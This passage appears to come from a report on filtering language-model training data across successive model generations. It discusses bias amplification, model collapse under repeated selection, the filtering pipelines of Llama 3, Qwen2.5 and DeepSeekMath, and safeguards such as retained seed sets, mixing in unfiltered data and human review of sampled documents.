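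A model that always gives the most likely answer tends to amplify a bias. If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors, such a model labels them all as nurses. A model that chose labels at random in the same proportions as the data would keep the share at two-thirds. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference in generated text. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive output, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the model searched for the most likely text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled.

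These experiments concern labels and text that models generated. A filter selects existing documents, so it can change their mix but can't add a false label or invent a sentence. A hard cutoff resembles always choosing the most likely label, because a small difference in score can decide whether a document stays.

Suppose dialect makes up 10% of a pool, and each round of filtering keeps 40% of the dialect pages and 55% of the others. If each round filters only the pages kept by the previous one, dialect falls to 2.2% of the data after five rounds. If each new model instead scores the whole original pool and the rates don't change, dialect falls to 7.5% in the first round and stays there. Its share could still fall further if models trained on less dialect had higher losses on it.

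In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied repeated selection of model-generated data. Their example is a hospital that can check generated records only against those of its own patients, and so keeps the most similar ones. In a simplified model with normally distributed data, they proved that the data converges on the selection target and its variance shrinks to zero, even if the developer keeps the data from every earlier round. Without selection, keeping the earlier data prevents this collapse.

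The data can narrow quickly when each generation replaces the last. Keeping the half of a normal distribution nearest its centre leaves only 14% of the variance, and a generator fitted to that half starts the next round from the narrower distribution. A developer who filters real web pages can avoid this by going back to the original pool.

The closest tests of a loss-based loop also used generated text. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), each model trained only on text generated by the previous model, filtered by how probable the previous model considered it. For a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, this filtering was no better than discarding text at random. For transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, it was clearly worse, and rare words disappeared faster.

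*No Model Required* (2026) reports that filtering by log-probability did not significantly improve diversity over six generations of fine-tuning. Filtering by the complexity of the text itself, measured without a model, did better. By the sixth generation, it had produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than training without a filter.

These results may exaggerate the danger for web text, because a rare word lost from a fully synthetic dataset has no other source. They also don't show that every repeated filter reduces variety. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points out that repeatedly reusing a finite collection removes rare forms even without a filter, and finds that selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure.

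### Filtering across model generations

Developers already use one generation of models to filter data for the next. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described its quality requirements to Llama 2's chat model and had it judge whether web documents met them. Meta then trained smaller classifiers on those judgements, because running Llama 2 on the whole collection would have taken too much compute. Meta also used similar classifiers to find pages with code and reasoning, and a Llama 2-based classifier to rank non-English text.

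*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba used Qwen2's instruction-following models to score training data on several qualities. It calls this a significant advance over the filter used for Qwen2 and attributes the improvement to Qwen2's broader multilingual training.

Neither company used loss as the score, and neither report isolates the effect of filtering with an earlier generation of model. Their loops also differ from Young's because each new generation trains on far more data than the last. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion, so most of Llama 3's training text can't have come from the data the earlier filter kept. Any bias in Llama 2's judgements could still carry over to Llama 3.

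A loop can also expand a small seed set. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) started with a collection of mathematical web pages and trained a fastText classifier to find similar ones in Common Crawl. It also classed a website as mathematical if the classifier had already collected more than 10% of its pages. After four rounds it had 35.5 million pages, containing 120 billion tokens. It stopped there because the third round had already collected nearly 98% of the fourth round's data. The loop was finding little new data by then, but it could still have been missing kinds of mathematical writing that the classifier didn't recognise.

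Filtering data in several stages doesn't necessarily create a loop in which each filter is trained on the data the previous one kept. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) reports that four stages of filtering with small models such as fastText raised the average score on two programming benchmarks from 41.6% to 46.8%. This result supports filtering in stages, but the report does not describe such a loop.

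### Safeguards

A developer can limit drift by keeping the original seed set in every round's training data. Arazo and colleagues found strong evidence for this in self-training. When 500 images had trusted labels, a batch of 100 contained only one of them on average. Blending pairs of images and their labels reduced the error rate from 52.4% to 32.1%. Adding a minimum of 16 trusted images per batch reduced it further, to 13.7%.

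If the same seed model scores the surviving pages against the same threshold, a second round of filtering removes nothing. Repeating the filter is useful only if the new model learns something from those pages, so the seed set should limit how much the model changes without preventing it from changing.

Keeping the seed set fixed also doesn't fill its gaps. Qiao and colleagues used a fixed selection target, and variety still collapsed. Their partial remedy combines information from several institutions into a shared reference without exchanging raw data, much as a developer might broaden a seed set.

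Adding unfiltered data in each round keeps the kinds of text that the seed set lacks in the training data. In their main method, Nicolicioiu and colleagues train one model continuously on the whole pool, with the selected 30% of pairs counted twice. The selected pairs make up about 46% of the training data, and the model can still learn from difficult pairs that an early round rejected.

After eight rounds on the smaller dataset, this model reached 9.6% on ImageNet, compared with 9.0% for a model trained on everything and 7.3% for one trained only on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP. The average over all 38 tasks was too noisy to show a difference between the method and training on everything. On a pool about ten times as large, mixing in unfiltered data also beat training only on the model's own selections.

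Including even a small random sample of the original pool in each round's training data sets a minimum share for each group of text. If the sample makes up 20% of the training data, text that makes up 10% of the pool can't fall below about 2% of the training data. Like a small addition to a seed set, this helps keep the next model's loss on such text from rising too far, provided there is enough of it for the model to learn from.

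Young proposes that people also check the results by reading a sample of documents from the final corpus, which is easier than interpreting a model's internal workings. If reviewers find no harmful documents in a random sample of 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the corpus is harmful. Detecting a problem that affects one document in 10,000 with the same confidence would take a sample of about 30,000. Sampling would not catch harm that comes from combining individually harmless documents.

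Reviewing only the final corpus would also miss the valid text that the loop deleted, so reviewers should sample the removed documents after every round, separately for each language and source type. Documents that pass one model and fail the next need particular attention, because the effects of a drifting filter would appear there first. Young also suggests studying them to learn how training data changes a model's judgement. If a growing share of these documents are valid, the developer should restore the valid ones and stop the loop.
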